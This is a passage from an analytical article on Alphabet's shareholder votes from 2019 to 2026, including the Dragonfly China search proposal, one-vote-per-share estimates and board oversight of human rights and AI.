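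The 348 million Class C shares help preserve this arrangement. Alphabet can pay employees in Class C stock without reducing the founders' share of the votes, and shareholders at the same meeting approved another three million of these shares for that purpose.

The insiders had an even larger share of the votes counted, because many outside shareholders did not vote. Alphabet counted about 659.7 million votes on each printed proposal. The founders' shares carried 391.9 million of these, or 59 per cent, and the insiders together had 67 per cent. If all the insiders opposed a proposal, it could get at most about 33 per cent.

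The founders could also have passed any proposal by themselves. Had Page and Brin supported the Dragonfly assessment, it would have won easily.

### The results

Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019), the company's official report to the SEC, gives these counts for the two proposals that Google employees presented and five others:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
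| 4: Equal voting | 198,006,368 | 460,834,473 | 859,873 | 30.0% |
| 6: Societal risk committee | 57,757,560 | 598,089,219 | 3,853,935 | 8.8% |
| 8: Majority election of directors | 200,177,935 | 458,684,478 | 838,301 | 30.3% |
| 11: Employee director | 11,577,257 | 647,233,858 | 889,599 | 1.8% |
| 13: Executive pay and sustainability | 63,801,439 | 592,757,722 | 3,141,543 | 9.7% |
| 14: Google search in China | 14,201,226 | 638,898,701 | 6,600,787 | 2.2% |
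| 15: Pay clawback | 162,592,876 | 495,082,316 | 2,025,522 | 24.6% |

The percentages include abstentions in the total because abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Proposal 14 drew unusually many abstentions, nearly half as many as its votes in favour.

The figures leave out "broker non-votes", which are shares that a broker is not allowed to vote on a contested matter because the shareholder gave no instructions. Each printed proposal had 37.7 million of them. Even if all of those shareholders had voted for Proposal 14, it would have reached only about 7 per cent.

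Some press reports mention fourteen proposals instead of thirteen. The extra one, on Alphabet's compliance with American sanctions, did not appear in the proxy statement. A shareholder presented it from the floor, and it received 139 votes.

### If every voting share had one vote

Alphabet doesn't publish vote results by share class, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how the insiders voted. A reasonable estimate starts by assuming that they cast all 44,315,482 of their Class B shares against each proposal, as the board recommended.

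Those shares carried 443,154,820 votes. At one vote each, they would have carried 44,315,482, or 398,839,338 fewer. Subtracting that difference from both the votes against and the total leaves a total of 260,861,376. The 14,201,226 votes for Proposal 14 are 5.4 per cent of that total.

The table below applies the same calculation to the other proposals. The last column removes the insiders' Class B shares altogether, to estimate what everyone else wanted.

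| Proposal | Official support | One vote per share | Without insiders' Class B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4: Equal voting | 30.0% | 76% | 91% |
| 6: Societal risk committee | 8.8% | 22% | 27% |
| 8: Majority election of directors | 30.3% | 77% | 92% |
| 11: Employee director | 1.8% | 4% | 5% |
| 13: Executive pay and sustainability | 9.7% | 24% | 29% |
| 14: Google search in China | 2.2% | 5% | 7% |
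| 15: Pay clawback | 24.6% | 62% | 75% |

The proposals for equal voting, majority election and the clawback would have passed. Proposal 7, which requested a report on sexual harassment, would have failed with 44 per cent, although about 53 per cent of the outside votes supported it.

The vote on the sanctions proposal gives some reason to trust the assumption about insiders. The proposal received 443,132,658 votes against, within about 22,000 of the number carried by the insiders' Class B shares. Nearly all the shares held through brokers went uncounted on that item, so the remaining votes came mainly from people who held shares directly. The match may be partly coincidence, but it would be surprising if the insiders had not voted.

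The estimate has two other weaknesses. It leaves out Class C, whose holders would also have gained a vote under Proposal 4, and no one can know how they would have voted. It also assumes that investors would have voted the same way if they had had a chance of winning. Some may support a proposal as a protest because they know it will fail.

The calculation also helps explain a figure for Irene Knapp's first proposal, which asked Alphabet to link executive pay to sustainability. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility said the proposal received "over 25% support" in 2018 but did not explain how it reached that number. If it counted all votes, roughly three-quarters of outside shareholders would have backed the proposal, assuming a similar turnout, and support would then have fallen to 9.7 per cent in 2019. The filers more likely left out the insiders' votes. On that basis, the 2019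 result was about 29 per cent, so support may have held steady or risen slightly.

### Why did other shareholders reject the Dragonfly proposal?

Outside shareholders were willing to oppose the board, casting about nine in ten of their votes for equal voting, but they cast fewer than one in fourteen for the Dragonfly assessment.

The large fund managers strongly influenced this result. BlackRock, Vanguard and Fidelity held 2.5, 2.9 and 2.1 per cent of Alphabet's votes. The official count doesn't show how each of them voted on Proposal 14, but the proposal received only 14.2 million votes in total. BlackRock had most recently disclosed sole voting power over 16,150,580 Class A shares, so unless it had since sold some, it cannot have voted all of them in favour. Nor can Vanguard's funds, which owned 21.9 million.

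The managers' usual policies explain the contrast fairly well. The filer of Proposal 8 quoted BlackRock's own guidelines in favour of majority voting for directors, and reported that BlackRock and T. Rowe Price had each supported 88.9 per cent of shareholder proposals for it. Fund managers can apply a rule like that at every company whose shares they hold. To vote on Dragonfly, they had to judge one product that Alphabet said nobody was building any more, and many probably saw no need for a study of it.

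Large asset managers might have been more sympathetic a few years later. Morningstar's *Proxy-Voting Insights* (2023) found that State Street supported more than 90 per cent of resolutions on human rights and the ethical use of technology, while BlackRock supported more than 70 per cent of those on civil rights and racial equity. Vanguard opposed every key resolution in the civil rights group. These figures are a poor guide to how managers voted in 2019, but they show that large managers can disagree sharply about this kind of proposal.

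The vote on Proposal 6 suggests that the Dragonfly assessment, Proposal 14, also lost votes because of its narrow focus on China. Proposal 6, for a board committee to oversee the effects of all Alphabet's products on society, won about 27 per cent of outside votes, four times Proposal 14's share. Knapp's proposal did slightly better. Proposal 11, for an employee director, won only about 5 per cent, less than Proposal 14.

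### The case for and against the founders' control

Alphabet's board defended the share structure as a source of stability. It quoted the founders' letter from Google's 2004 stock market flotation, which told investors they were "placing an unusual long term bet on the team", and argued that this had allowed the company to innovate and grow. Anyone who bought the shares knew the terms, and many bought them for that reason. The board also said that its independent chairman, John Hennessy, and the other independent directors could hold Page and Brin to account.

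NorthStar Asset Management, the investment firm behind Proposal 4, replied that Page and Brin held a majority of the votes while owning less than 13 per cent of the stock. Other shareholders therefore carried most of the financial risk of a bad decision and had no way to overrule it. NorthStar also cited the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, which wanted companies to phase out unequal voting structures within seven years. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices had stopped adding companies with several share classes to its main American indices. The Hill's *Google rejects shareholder resolution saying company should be broken up* reported a broader complaint from critics of Silicon Valley that these structures had shielded the industry from proper oversight.

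The board's argument about consent is partly fair, since nobody had to buy Google shares in 2004. It is less convincing for index funds, which hold Alphabet because it is in the index. The board also noted that a majority of votes had approved the creation of Class C in 2012. That vote is weak evidence of consent because, by NorthStar's account, more than 85 per cent of outside shareholders voted against the proposal and it passed because of the insiders' extra votes.

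The argument about stability is harder to dismiss. A founder who can't lose a vote can give up profits on principle, which may have made it easier for Google to withdraw from censored search in 2010, but the same control would let the founder return to it. Hennessy's independence doesn't settle the matter either, because Page and Brin had the votes to decide whether he stayed on the board.

Proposal 8's filer wanted Alphabet to require a majority vote to elect each director. At the time, Alphabet elected directors by plurality, so when there were as many candidates as seats, a candidate could win with a single vote. The board replied that plurality was the standard rule under Delaware law and prevented "failed elections" that would leave seats empty.

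The change would probably not have removed anyone in 2019. Ann Mather did worst, with 101.9 million votes withheld. That is close to half of the outside votes, but only about 39 per cent if every voting share counts once. Alphabet later adopted a milder version of the rule. The filer had requested automatic removal, but by 2026 a director who failed to win a majority had to offer to resign, and a board committee would review the offer.

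Supporters of Proposal 15 wanted a clawback policy, which would let Alphabet recover pay from executives, after the company's handling of sexual misconduct allegations had damaged its finances and reputation. Gerry Hudson, a trustee of the union-linked SEIU Master Trust, argued that harassment was a significant risk for investors as well as for the women it affected. Outside shareholders seem to have found this persuasive, since about three-quarters of their votes went to the proposal.

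### Human rights on the board, 2020 to 2025

Investors made a similar request to Proposal 6 in 2020. They asked for a committee of independent directors to oversee how Alphabet managed its effects on human rights, according to ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*. The lead filers now included large European asset managers such as Robeco and Hermes, and the co-filers included the investment arms of Aviva and AXA.

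In November 2019 more than 80 institutions, with nearly $10 trillion in assets under management and advice, wrote privately to Alphabet to ask for a meeting, and it refused. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, the filers' appeal to other shareholders, cited Dragonfly as a threat to free expression and as a reason Alphabet might struggle to keep its staff. Proposal 14 had lost heavily, but Dragonfly, the project it concerned, became evidence in a broader campaign with much wealthier backers.

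The board opposed the committee. It also opposed a separate 2020 proposal to put a human rights expert on the board, replying that such experience was one of a "myriad of skills" it already considered. Morningstar's *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google* (2020) reports that the board recommended votes against every shareholder proposal that year, as it had for all 25 between 2017 and 2019, none of which won a majority.

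Alphabet made one concession in 2020, when it added civil and human rights to its audit committee's charter, the document that sets out the committee's duties. This gave shareholders part of what they wanted, by making a specific group of directors responsible for the subject. Some investors still doubted that the committee was doing the job, and a 2023 proposal questioning its oversight won 8.4 per cent of the vote, according to ICCR (2023).

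The concession lasted about five years. In June 2025 Alphabet settled a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the board of allowing anticompetitive behaviour, agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years and to reorganise how it oversaw legal compliance. That October it created a Risk and Compliance Committee and removed the reference to civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter. SHARE, a Canadian association that works on behalf of pension funds and other investors, describes this sequence in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026). The current charter, on Alphabet's *Audit Committee* page, mentions neither human rights nor AI.

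The board said it had kept responsibility for these subjects and divided it among the full board and several committees. It argued that broad wording let them "be nimble and flexible" as risks changed. SHARE answered that without a written duty, shareholders could not be sure any committee was monitoring the risks regularly.

The practical change may be small, because Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee has the same three members as the audit committee. But SHARE is right that shareholders lost something they could cite, since a charter that names human rights gives them grounds to ask what the committee has done about the subject.

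### The votes of June 2026

At the June 2026 meeting, SHARE responded with Proposal 12, which asked Alphabet to write oversight of AI, including its effects on human rights, into the audit committee's charter. It won 3.7 per cent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official count, estimates that it would have received 11.5 per cent without Class B votes. The same analysis suggests that the proposal had already influenced the company, because Alphabet created the new risk committee before the vote. SHARE's account makes this doubtful, since the committee came out of the lawsuit and the same reorganisation removed the wording on human rights.

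Zevin Asset Management, which had filed Knapp's proposal, led another campaign that year. Its Proposal 11 asked for a report on gaps in Alphabet's oversight of customer and user data, including how governments use its cloud and AI services. Azzad, which had filed the Dragonfly proposal, joined the coalition, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed the proposal (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). It received 6 per cent of the vote, or an estimated 18.5 per cent without Class B shares. The founders had enough votes to block it, but it would again have failed without their opposition.

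The proposal for equal voting was different. NorthStar's latest version asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years, or on another timetable that the board could justify, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc* (2026). It received 31.1 per cent support, compared with 30.0 per cent in 2019, 30.7 per cent by the count in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), and 30.6 per cent in 2025.

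The campaign had almost no votes left to win, although these results make it look stalled. With every Class B share opposed, no proposal could have received more than about 32 per cent in 2026. Excluding Class B shares, support for equal voting was an estimated 96 per cent. If each Class B share had carried one vote, support would have been about 79 per cent, slightly above the comparable estimate for 2019.

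Page and Brin's own share of the votes had meanwhile grown, from 51.2 per cent in 2019 to 52.7 per cent.
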